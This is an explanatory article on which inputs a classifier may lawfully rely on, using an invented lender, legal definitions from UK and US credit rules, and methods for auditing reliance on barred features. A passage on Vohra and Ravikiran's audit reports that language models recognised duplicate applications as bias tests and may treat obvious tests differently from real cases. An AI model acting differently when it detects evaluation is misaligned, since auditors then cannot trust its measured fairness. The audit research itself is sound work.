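# Legitimate and discriminatory features: which inputs a classifier may rely on

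## Features, classifiers and protected attributes

A classifier is a rule that turns recorded facts about a case into a decision or a label. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. A person can write such a rule by hand, or a computer program can fit one to thousands of past cases, but either way somebody chooses which facts go in. Law and common morality restrict the use of facts such as race, sex or religion. The most direct way to express this restriction is to sort the facts into those a decision may rest on and those it may not. This is hard, mostly because facts about people are related to each other. An address or a browsing history can reveal a good deal about someone's race or sex.

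Researchers have not agreed on a vocabulary for the inputs a classifier may or may not rely on. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and the same idea has several names across computer science and law. A feature is one recorded fact about a case that a classifier can take as input, such as income. Statisticians tend to say "covariate", and lawyers say "characteristic" or "criterion". A legitimate feature, also called admissible, explanatory or exempt, is one the decision may rely on. A barred feature, which some writers call "discriminatory" or "inadmissible", is one the decision may not rely on.

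### A lender with three features

In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The lender knows each applicant's group, the district where they live (North or South), and whether their income is steady.

| Group | District | Applicants with steady income | Chance that each repays | Applicants with unsteady income | Chance that each repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
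| A | North | 240 | 0.9 | 160 | 0.6 |
| A | South | 60 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.6 |
| B | North | 40 | 0.8 | 60 | 0.4 |
| B | South | 160 | 0.8 | 240 | 0.4 |

The chance of repayment depends only on group and income. Once the lender knows both, district adds no information about repayment. For example, a group A applicant with a steady income repays with probability 0.9 in both the North and the South. Suppose everyone agrees that income is a legitimate feature and group is a barred one, while district is disputed. District is a fact about where someone lives, but most of group A lives in the North and most of group B in the South.

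The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values. Three features with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which are the eight cells of applicants in the table. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Most combinations in a real lender's feature space therefore describe nobody who has ever applied, but the classifier must still give an output for each one.

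The table also treats a population as a fixed list of types of people, each with a weight, as statisticians routinely do. For example, 240 of the 1,000 applicants are steady earners from group A in the North, so that type has weight 0.24. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that this leaves out a lot. Real populations change, sometimes fast, while the list stays the same whatever anyone does. A lender that used last decade's list would base its decisions on outdated proportions.

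### From a chance of repayment to a decision

Formally, a classifier is a function *f* that assigns a decision to every point *x* of the feature space. The lender's decision is to approve or refuse. What the lender would like to know is *Y*, which equals 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if not, but *Y* lies in the future. The best available substitute is the probability of repayment given the features,

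*r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call a risk score. The decision then comes from a threshold: approve if the score is above some number *t*, and otherwise refuse.

The right value of *t* depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose a loan to someone who defaults costs the lender *c*, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs it *d*. If the chance of repayment is *p*, approval has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* and refusal has an expected cost of *pd*. Approval is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* < *pd*, or *p* > *c*/(*c* + *d*). With equal costs the threshold is one half, and the resulting classifier makes the fewest mistakes of any that uses the same features. If a default costs three times as much as a missed customer, the threshold rises to three quarters. Most real lenders lose more on a bad loan than they earn on a good one, so one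 half is too low for them, but the invented lender uses it to keep the arithmetic simple.

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) reaches the same result from a more general starting point. Its decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, which, with two outcomes and two actions, means comparing a predicted probability with a threshold. Regulation B, the US federal rules on discrimination in lending, has a less mathematical version. The copy held by Lexaris defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant".

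One assumption in this set-up is that the decision does not change the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a student whom a school flags as likely to drop out and who then gets extra help, which makes dropping out less likely. In lending, the decision can make the predicted outcome more likely, because an applicant who looks risky may be charged a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

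The example also assumes that the lender knows the probabilities. Real lenders estimate them from past loans, and Sargeant and Magnusson stress that the estimates carry sampling error, mistakes in the recorded outcomes and faults in the model, any of which can matter legally. Giving the invented lender exact probabilities is unrealistic but useful, because any remaining unfairness cannot be blamed on bad data. Even exact probabilities depend on which features the lender uses. A lender that uses income alone has one probability for all applicants with steady incomes. It is an average over both groups, so it differs from the 0.9 and the 0.8 in the table.

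### What makes an attribute protected

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that discrimination concerns socially salient categories that have been the basis for unjustified and systematically adverse treatment in the past. The list of protected attributes therefore comes from history and politics rather than statistics, and it varies from place to place.

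The UK protects nine characteristics, according to Sargeant and Magnusson: race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements, has a different list. According to LexBlog, it covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. The last two would be unusual on a general list, and disability is not included. Teaching notes from Carnegie Mellon University mention caste as something US law does not cover, and add that protection is arguably an ethical requirement everywhere, regardless of the law.

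Many features that seem unfair to use are not legally protected. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine an algorithm that refuses a loan because the applicant has an Android phone rather than an iPhone. Many people would call that unfair, because it penalises someone for how much they spent on a phone. But it would be lawful in the UK, where spending habits, income and poverty are not protected characteristics. Context also matters, because the law binds employers, landlords, government and providers of goods and services, but leaves people free to choose their friends on any basis.

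An attribute can be protected without being barred. Age is on the American credit list, yet Regulation B, in the edition that govinfo (2017) holds, allows a lender to use age as a predictive variable in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer credit, a system that scores age must not count old age against applicants who are 62 or over (CFPB). In the invented example, group is barred without exception.

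The lender may not use an applicant's group, even though it helps predict repayment. At either level of income, applicants from group B repay less often than applicants from group A, so a lender that cared only about its losses would want to know the group. If group membership did not help predict repayment, a ban on using it would cost the lender nothing, and few lenders would object.

Recording a protected attribute means choosing categories, and that choice has effects. According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, "age" in the statute means belonging to an age group, which can be a single year of age or a range of ages, so the same person belongs to many groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that categories can do harm if they are too coarse, too fine or wrong. They add that one can always merge several attributes, such as race and sex, into one variable with more values,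 but that this does not capture the particular disadvantages of people who belong to more than one protected group.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute. The lender would discriminate directly if it approved applicants with unsteady incomes from group A and refused those from group B. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. The British *Equality Act 2010* calls such a rule a "provision, criterion or practice". If the lender approved only steady earners, it would apply the same rule to everybody, but the rule would exclude more of group B, where fewer people have steady incomes, and the lender might have to justify it. The nearest US terms are disparate treatment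 and disparate impact, but they are not exact equivalents. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that direct discrimination in the UK is broader than disparate treatment, partly because the decision-maker's motive is irrelevant to it.

Computer scientists borrowed the American legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) use "treatment disparity" for an algorithm formally treating members of protected groups differently and "impact disparity" for outcomes that differ across groups, even unintentionally. The second term is purely statistical, so a gap in approval rates is an impact disparity even if the lender has a good reason for it. The gap is unlawful only if that reason is missing or too weak.

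Older American material on lending predates recent challenges to disparate-impact liability. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page records a final rule of April 22, 2026 under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives July 21 as the date it took effect. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Two civil-society organisations sued over the credit rule in October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

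### Three uses of an attribute

A lender could use an applicant's recorded race or sex to make a decision, to train a classifier or to carry out an audit, and a ban on one of these uses need not ban the others. People often say that a lender "uses" race or sex without specifying which use they mean.

In the most familiar use of a protected attribute, the classifier takes the applicant's group as an input to its decision, so two applicants who differ only in group can get different answers. This is what people usually mean when they say a feature is barred.

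During training, a lender could fit its rule to past loans with the group column included, adjust the rule until the two groups have similar approval rates, and then remove the column, so that the finished rule uses only income and district. Lipton and colleagues call methods of this kind "disparate learning processes". Changing only an applicant's group can never change the finished classifier's decision, but Lipton and colleagues show that such methods reintroduce treatment disparity indirectly when the remaining features correlate with the protected one. The invented lender can raise group B's approvals without looking at group only by favouring whatever is more common in group B, such as living in the South. This would help applicants from group A who live in the South and hurt applicants from group B who live in the North.

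An audit compares approval rates in group A with those in group B, either after the decisions or alongside them, and has no effect on any single applicant. The comparison is impossible without the group column, so a lender that never records group cannot easily find out whether its rule disadvantages one group more than another.

American credit rules keep these purposes apart. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* covers what a lender may collect, and another section covers how it may use the information. In general, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, but it may do so to test its own compliance if it tells applicants that they need not answer. But under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a lender that receives an application to buy or refinance the applicant's main home must ask for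 ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. If applicants decline, the lender must note their ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from their appearance or surname. Mortgage lenders therefore have on file information that they must keep out of their decisions. Lenders making ordinary car loans usually have no such record to check their own decisions against.

Sargeant and Magnusson say the UK has no general prohibition on knowing or considering a protected characteristic, but they find no UK legal guidance on using one in automated decisions. They think the American focus on inputs has misled computer scientists into recommending that developers routinely delete protected attributes.

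How much an audit can establish also depends on what other data the auditor has. In May 2026 the CFPB reduced the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, dropping the reasons for denial. An outsider who knows the owners' race and the lender's decisions can still measure a gap in approvals, but has less evidence about whether income, district or race itself caused it.

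## Splitting the feature space and the classifiers that remain

Dividing features into legitimate and barred ones rules out every classifier that relies on a barred feature, so the lender has to choose from the rest. In small cases, one can count the remaining classifiers and work out how much accuracy the lender gives up.

### From flagged values to barred features

The idea of sorting inputs this way entered computer science through data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini introduced the notion of a discriminatory classification rule in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008). Berendt and Preibusch credit them with the term "potentially discriminatory items" in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining* (2014). An item is a feature with a particular value, such as "sex = female".

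In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the longer journal version, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini have an analyst start by listing the items that might mark out a disadvantaged group. Everything else counts as potentially non-discriminatory. They tried this on the German Credit dataset, which labels 1,000 bank account holders as good or bad credit risks. Their list had four items: women who were not single, people older than about 52, unemployed or unskilled non-residents, and foreign workers. Single men were not on the list, although "single man" and "married woman" are values of the same feature. The list could also include combinations, because people can face discrimination for a combination of characteristics when neither would cause it alone. One of their examples is older people in weak economic conditions.

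A rule that mentioned a listed item was only potentially discriminatory. Ruggieri and colleagues tested it by comparing how often the bad outcome occurs with the item in the rule and with the item removed. In one of their examples, 25% of people in New York City get a bad credit rating, but 75% of black people in the city do. The ratio is 3, and the analyst decides what ratio is too high.

The invented lender shows how lenient this can be. Suppose it uses all its features and refuses every unsteady earner in group B but none in group A. It then refuses 60% of unsteady earners overall (300 of 500) and 100% of those in group B, a ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An analyst who set the limit at 3 would accept the rule, even though group alone determines which unsteady earners get a loan.

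Later work moved towards a stricter and simpler division. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), a thesis, describes ways of converting discriminatory rules into "legitimate (non-discriminatory) classification rules". *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) applies the division to whole features. It also uses the German Credit data, and it bars age, sex, employment and foreigner status, which is close to the list from 2008. Unlike that list, it bars sex for men as well as women. It also has no tolerated ratio, so a classifier is disqualified if a barred feature affects even one decision.

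Le Merrer and Trédan say they did not invent the split. They needed it to study whether a company that runs a classifier on its own servers can lie about the reasons for its decisions, as a nightclub bouncer can when he turns someone away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes.

### The definition of a legitimate classifier

Le Merrer and Trédan write an input as *x* = (*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>), where *x*<sub>l</sub> holds the values of the legitimate features and *x*<sub>d</sub> the values of the barred ones. A classifier *C* is legitimate if and only if

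*C*(*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>) = *C*(*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>′) for every *x*<sub>l</sub> and every pair *x*<sub>d</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>′.

If the lender bars both group and district, *x*<sub>l</sub> is the applicant's income and *x*<sub>d</sub> is the combination of group and district. To meet the condition, a classifier must give all four kinds of steady earner the same decision as each other, and likewise for all four kinds of unsteady earner.

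A legitimate classifier *C* is therefore a function of *x*<sub>l</sub> alone. To prove this, let *x*<sub>d</sub>\* be any fixed value of the barred features, and let *g*(*x*<sub>l</sub>) = *C*(*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>\*), which depends only on the legitimate features. Because *C* is legitimate, replacing *x*<sub>d</sub> with *x*<sub>d</sub>\* leaves the decision unchanged, so *C*(*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>) = *C*(*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>\*) = *g*(*x*<sub>l</sub>) for every applicant (*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>). Conversely, if a classifier's decisions depend only on *x*<sub>l</sub>, changing *x*<sub>d</sub> cannot affect them, so the classifier is legitimate.

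A lender with a legitimate classifier could delete the barred columns from every new application and make the same decisions. Those decisions may not be sensible, since a classifier that approves only people with unsteady incomes is also legitimate.

The definition can mislead when some combinations of features cannot occur. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, give the example of staff records with separate "male" and "female" columns, where everybody is exactly one of the two. A company's rule awards a bonus to men who met their goals and to women who met their goals. Changing only the "male" entry for a man who met his goals produces somebody who is neither male nor female, and the rule denies that person a bonus. The rule therefore appears to rely on sex, although among real employees it depends only on whether they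 met their goals.

Cooper and Bousdira's remedy is to compare only combinations that can occur. They prove that a classifier passes this weaker test exactly when one can extend it to the impossible combinations in a way that satisfies the original definition. But they also show that a classifier that copies the barred feature can pass the weaker test. This happens when the legitimate features together determine the barred one, because then no two possible people differ only in the barred feature and there is nothing to compare. All eight combinations occur among the invented lender's applicants, so the two versions of the definition agree there.

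### How many classifiers remain

The lender's feature space has 8 points, with two possible decisions at each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 classifiers.

If a classifier may not use one feature, such as group, it must give the same decision to each pair of points that differ only in that feature. For example, a steady earner in the North must get the same decision whether they belong to group A or group B. This leaves four independent decisions instead of eight, so 2⁴ = 16 classifiers remain. Barring district as well leaves two decisions and 2² = 4 classifiers: approve everyone, refuse everyone, approve only steady earners, or approve only unsteady earners.

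There are 2^(2^*n*) possible classifiers on *n* binary features, and barring *k* of the features leaves 2^(2^(*n*−*k*)). Each barred feature reduces the number to its square root. With ten features there are about 10³⁰⁸ classifiers. Barring one feature removes almost all of them, but the remaining 10¹⁵⁴ or so are still far more than anyone could list.

Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that, for any applicant, exactly half of the legitimate classifiers accept and half refuse. If the lender refuses an unsteady earner, two of the four legitimate classifiers would have done the same. A single refusal therefore cannot show that the lender relied on a barred feature, which is why tests for reliance compare pairs of applicants.

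### Linear models and decision trees

Lenders usually fit a model of a particular form rather than choosing among all possible classifiers. Barring a feature restricts each form differently.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves if the total is above a cut-off. The obvious way to make it legitimate is to set the weights on barred features to zero. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) compares this with fitting a separate model to each group, using the example of logistic regression, a linear model that converts the total into a probability. A group-blind model has one set of weights for everyone, while split models have one set per group. A lender with a group-blind model therefore cannot add a bonus or penalty for belonging to a group, or count a steady income more heavily in one group than in the other.

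A weight of zero is sufficient but not always necessary, though it is much safer than a nonzero weight. Suppose the lender gives 4 points for a steady income and 1 point for belonging to group A, and approves anyone with more than 2 points. Steady earners score 4 or 5 and unsteady earners score 0 or 1, so group never changes a decision and the classifier is legitimate. But if the lender lowered the cut-off to half a point, it would approve unsteady earners from group A while still refusing those from group B. If it also used the score to set interest rates, applicants from the two groups would pay different rates even under the original cut-off.

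Even with no feature barred, linear models can express only 104 of the 256 possible classifiers on three binary features. If one feature is barred, they can express 14 of the 16 legitimate classifiers, and if two are barred, they can express all four. The two of the 16 they cannot express are the classifier that approves applicants with exactly one of the two remaining characteristics and the one that does the reverse, because no weighted sum can produce either rule.

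A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or the decision. In the most accurate tree for the invented lender, the first question is whether the applicant's income is steady. If it is, the tree approves the applicant. If not, the next question is which group the applicant belongs to, and the tree approves group A and refuses group B. Making this tree legitimate means replacing the question about group with either a decision or a question about a legitimate feature.

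Le Merrer and Trédan give a procedure that keeps whichever branch the applicant would have followed. For an unsteady earner from group A, this produces a tree that approves everyone. For one from group B, it produces a tree that approves only steady earners. Each tree is legitimate on its own, but a lender that switches between them according to the applicant's group is still using group. *The Bouncer Problem* describes how a dishonest company makes each decision look innocent this way, by showing every applicant a legitimate tree that matches the decision they got. An honest lender would have to choose one tree and use it for everybody, and the choice affects how many mistakes it makes.

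### What the restriction costs in accuracy

A legitimate classifier must give the same decision to everyone with the same *x*<sub>l</sub>, so what matters is how likely those people are to repay on average. Write *r*(*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>) for the chance of repayment given all the features. The average over the barred features is

*r̄*(*x*<sub>l</sub>) = Σ P(*x*<sub>d</sub> | *x*<sub>l</sub>) *r*(*x*<sub>l</sub>, *x*<sub>d</sub>),

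where the sum runs over all values of *x*<sub>d</sub>. Approving everyone with this *x*<sub>l</sub> is right for a share *r̄* of them, and refusing them all is right for a share 1 − *r̄*. The most accurate legitimate classifier therefore approves when *r̄* is above one half. The lender does not need to know anyone's group to calculate *r̄*, because it is simply the repayment rate among people with the same legitimate features.

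The loss comes from the applicants for whom this decision differs from the best decision given all the features. If an applicant's chance of repayment is *r*, the better decision is right with probability *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger, and the worse decision is right with the smaller of the two. The difference is |2*r* − 1|. The total loss of accuracy is therefore

Σ P(*x*) |2*r*(*x*) − 1|,

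summed only over the points *x* where the two classifiers disagree. Where the barred feature would not have changed the best decision, barring it costs nothing, however well it predicts repayment.

The table below compares two classifiers for the invented lender, one that uses all three features and one that uses income alone. The table merges North and South, which have the same repayment rates.

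| Group | Income | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Best decision, all features | Correct on average | Best decision, income alone | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steady | 300 | 0.9 | Approve | 270 | Approve | 270 |
| A | Unsteady | 200 | 0.6 | Approve | 120 | Refuse | 80 |
| B | Steady | 200 | 0.8 | Approve | 160 | Approve | 160 |
| B | Unsteady | 300 | 0.4 | Refuse | 180 | Refuse | 180 |
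| Total | | 1,000 | | | 730 | | 690 |

With all its features, the lender is right about 73.0% of applicants. With income alone, it sees a repayment rate of 0.86 for steady earners and 0.48 for unsteady earners. It therefore approves the steady earners, refuses the rest, and is right about 69.0% of applicants. The whole loss in accuracy comes from the 200 unsteady earners in group A, who repay at a rate of 0.6. They make up 0.2 of the applicants, so the loss is 0.2 × |2 × 0.6 − 1| = 0.04, or four percentage points.

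The other three legitimate classifiers do worse. Approving everyone is right 67.0% of the time, refusing everyone 33.0%, and approving only unsteady earners 31.0%. A lender that pruned its tree by keeping group A's branch would approve everyone, and so lose six points of accuracy instead of four. The number of classifiers ruled out is a poor guide to the accuracy lost, since the lender gives up 252 of its 256 classifiers but only four points. These figures are for a lender that bars both district and group, and they would change if it kept district.

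The 0.48 average depends on the mix of groups among people with unsteady incomes, 40% of whom are in group A. If group A made up more than half, the average would rise above 0.5, and the best classifier based on income alone would approve everyone with an unsteady income, including those from group B. The decision about an applicant can therefore depend on the mix of groups among people with the same income, even though it cannot depend on the applicant's own group.

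The cost also depends on the threshold. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) models a bank whose gain from a good loan and loss from a bad one can vary with the type of loan, so the threshold varies too. The argument about averages still holds as long as those gains and losses do not depend on the barred feature. For the invented lender, barring group and district has a cost only if the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9, because only at those thresholds would the lender make different decisions for the two groups at the same income. At a threshold of 0.75, the ban would cost the lender nothing, because it would approve steady earners and refuse everyone else whether or not it knew their group.

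Wang and colleagues find that group-blind classifiers lose the most performance when the groups have different chances of the outcome but look alike in their other features. If the groups look very different, the loss is small, because the other features already reveal much about group membership. Suppose every steady earner belonged to group A and every unsteady earner to group B. Income would then reveal group completely, so barring group would neither reduce the lender's accuracy nor prevent it from distinguishing the groups, which is the difficulty with proxies.

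Wang and colleagues judge a classifier by how well it does for the group it serves worst, which can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by overall accuracy. With all its features, the lender classifies 78% of group A and 68% of group B correctly. With income alone, it classifies 70% and 68% correctly. Overall accuracy falls, but accuracy for group B, the worse-served group, stays the same.

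All of this assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that with limited data, separate models for each group do not always beat a single one, because a model fitted to a small group can reflect chance patterns instead of real ones. A lender with few past loans to group B might lose less than four points by ignoring group membership, or even gain.

### What the definition leaves open

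The definition takes the list of barred features as given. Ruggieri and colleagues leave the list to the analyst who is looking for discrimination. Le Merrer and Trédan call the barred set "an arbitrary subset of the input features", and their reasons for barring a feature include trade secrets and bad press as well as the law. Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice to experts in each field. The mathematics is the same whoever chooses the features and for whatever reason, so deciding whether the lender should bar district as a feature requires separate grounds for calling a feature legitimate.

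The list can also change while the features stay the same. Berendt and Preibusch give the example of insurance in the European Union, where member states could let insurers use sex to set premiums until December 2012, when a 2011 court ruling against the exemption took effect. They also note that a multinational company may need different lists in different countries. The same classifier can therefore be legitimate in one place and not in another.

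A harder problem arises when a feature is acceptable in some uses but not in others. In American credit scoring, for example, a lender may use age, but not against applicants who are 62 or over. If the lender treats age as barred, the definition rules out classifiers that favour older applicants, even though the rule allows them, and if age is treated as legitimate, it permits classifiers that the rule forbids because they penalise those applicants. This happens because the definition cannot distinguish a change in someone's favour from a change against them.

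Combinations of features cause a similar problem. Berendt and Preibusch discuss discrimination against mothers at work, which an employer could practise while treating fathers and women without children well. Creating a new feature, "mother", and barring it would not be enough if sex and parenthood both remained available, because a classifier could combine them. The older approach of listing combinations of values could describe the problem directly. Moving to whole features made the definition much cleaner but lost this flexibility.

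The definition also applies only to the finished classifier, not to how the lender chose it. The lender could use the group column to find which of the four income-only classifiers was worst for group B and adopt it on purpose. That classifier would still be legitimate, because its decision about each applicant would depend only on income.

Other definitions of unawareness differ on this point or are vague about it. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) requires that protected attributes are "not explicitly used in the prediction process", which could easily be read as leaving training out. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) has a broader version that excludes the protected attribute from the construction of the score and the choice of threshold. A lender might compare approval rates in the two groups under several cut-offs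 and then pick one cut-off for everybody. Le Merrer and Trédan's definition clearly allows this, but the broader version seems to forbid it, even if the lender's aim was to narrow the gap between the groups.

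## Testing whether a classifier relies on barred features

An auditor can test a classifier against the definition of legitimacy by submitting two applications that agree on every legitimate feature and differ in one or more barred ones. If the decisions differ, the classifier relies on a barred feature. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such inputs an "incoherent pair". They compare the test to associations sending several people to a nightclub's door who differ only in, say, skin colour. The auditor has to work from the decisions because a provider's explanations cannot establish that its classifier ignores a barred feature.

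### One pair proves reliance

Suppose the invented lender promises to ignore group and district but runs its most accurate classifier, which approves all steady earners and the unsteady earners from group A. An auditor submits an unsteady earner from the North twice, once as a member of group A and once as a member of group B. The lender approves the first application and refuses the second, which shows, without any statistics, that it relies on group. An auditor who submitted only steady earners would not detect this, however many applications they sent, because the lender approves them all.

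Any classifier that is not legitimate has at least one such pair, so trying every input would always show whether a classifier is legitimate. This is easy for the invented lender, which has only eight possible inputs. With thirty yes-or-no features, one of them barred, there are about 537 million pairs to check, and a classifier that treats the two inputs differently in just one pair still relies on the barred feature. Le Merrer and Trédan add that a provider can block users who send too many queries.

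An auditor can also change several barred features at once. This usually turns up more differences, but it does not show which feature was responsible. To find out, the auditor can make the same changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. The first and last decisions differ, so the decision must change at some step, and the classifier relies on the feature changed at that step. (This works only if every profile along the way is a possible one.)

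The proof depends on two conditions. The applications must agree on every legitimate feature, which is hard to guarantee when the auditor does not know what the provider records. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 features for placing adverts on Facebook. The classifier must also always give the same answer to the same input. If its answers vary at random, two different decisions may be due to chance, and the auditor has to submit each application several times.

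### How many pairs to try

To see how often random pairs reveal reliance, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data. The networks classified about 77% of applicants correctly. The researchers then gave each of 50 profiles held out of training the barred-feature values of the other 49 in turn, which made 2,450 altered profiles.

| Feature swapped | Decisions changed, average | Standard deviation across networks (points) | Pairs needed for 99% confidence | Pairs printed in the paper |
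|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 1.48 | 246 | 490 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 0.51 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 1.65 | 327 | 368 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 2.17 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 3.13 | 107 | 160 |

The fourth column comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of all pairs reveals reliance, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For this to be at most 1%, the auditor needs

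*n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*).

Le Merrer and Trédan also say they want 99% confidence, but they print larger numbers, which match a confidence level of 99.9% with the entries for employment and age swapped.

The 107 clean pairs in the table rule out, with 99% confidence, only a classifier whose decisions change as often as these networks' did on average. They don't make it 99% certain that a classifier is legitimate. After 1,000 clean pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.46%. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, that is about 460 people who would have got a different decision with different barred features. The networks also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to how many pairs a particular network would need. For sex/status, the standard deviation is almost twice the average.

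The result also depends on how the auditor makes the pairs. When Le Merrer and Trédan gave one barred feature a random value instead of one from a real profile, 8.09% of decisions changed. Random values produce more unusual applicants, since an age drawn evenly between 18 and 100 is often far from that of a typical borrower. Many swaps between real profiles also leave the feature unchanged, because both profiles have the same value. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), fewer than 5% of the borrowers were foreign workers, but the widely used release of the data reverses the code, so that fewer than 5% appear to be German. Two random profiles therefore differ in this feature less than 10% of the time. If 2.27% of all swaps changed the decision, then roughly a quarter or more of the swaps that altered the feature must have changed it, which means these networks relied on foreigner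 status much more than the table suggests.

The 0.27% figure for sex/status cannot measure reliance on sex. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, states that single men and women who are not single share a code, so nobody can recover a person's sex from the variable. Replacing a single man's value with a married woman's would leave the input unchanged. Many fairness studies have nevertheless extracted sex from this variable. The loans also date from 1973 to 1975, so the experiment is better evidence about the test than about modern lending.

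### Why average gaps can miss reliance

A simpler audit compares the average outcome for each group. It can miss reliance completely, because decisions that change in one direction cancel out those that change in the other.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite job applicants to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a name typical of black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial gap, favouring black-sounding names by 0.14 percentage points. Yet it gave the two applications different decisions in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), favouring the white-sounding name in 871 and the black-sounding name in 904. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points but gave different decisions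 in only 5.8% of pairs. By the pair test, the newer model relies on names at least as much as the older one, despite its much smaller average gap.

It is less clear whether the classifier relies on race. Gao and colleagues did not swap one white-sounding name for another, so we cannot tell how many decisions would change with any new name, regardless of race. They also set each model's randomness to zero and assume that this makes its answers deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caution that this setting does not guarantee identical answers, so some of the pairs that received different decisions could be noise. Running each application twice and adding pairs of same-race names would have answered both objections.

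Vohra and Ravikiran also varied only the names, in 40,726 requests to five language models about hiring, lending and medical triage. They compared group averages, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They warn that this result does not certify that the models are fair, and that an audit covers only the wording and format it uses. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted biases of known size. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

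Their study also shows how testing can go wrong. When they gave the models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked all four equal every time. But the models did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran cannot say whether the models ranked the copies equal because the content was identical or because the test was obvious. A model may treat an obvious test pair differently from a real application. In another part of the study, an apparent disadvantage of 0.32 for black-sounding names shrank to 0.01 once the researchers noticed that the two groups of names had been attached to applications with different legitimate features.

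### Searching for a pair

An auditor with access to the classifier itself can search for two inputs that differ only in barred features but get different outputs. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) do this in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* by joining two copies of a network. Both copies receive the same legitimate features, but their barred features can differ, and a final unit outputs 1 if the copies disagree. The network relies on a barred feature exactly when some input makes the final unit output 1.

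The search starts from one input and records whether each hidden unit in the network is on or off. Each state can be written as an inequality that the input must satisfy. The program reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, to look for an input that meets the new list. It runs that input through both copies of the network, records any new conditions, and repeats until the copies give different decisions or there are no combinations of conditions left to try. In a tiny network that Huang and colleagues use as a demonstration, the seventh round shows that the inputs (1, 2) and (0, 2), which differ only in the barred first feature, get different decisions.

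Huang and colleagues tried solver-based searches on 25 networks. The version that starts from individual profiles found a pair in 23 of them, compared with 19 for an earlier tool. Four of the 23 were bank models in which random sampling had found no reliance on age, and the search took about ten hours on one of these. But the earlier tool found a pair in a German Credit model where the new one failed. In another experiment, the search still found a pair after retraining had cut the share of sampled inputs that revealed reliance from 9.33% to 1.00%.

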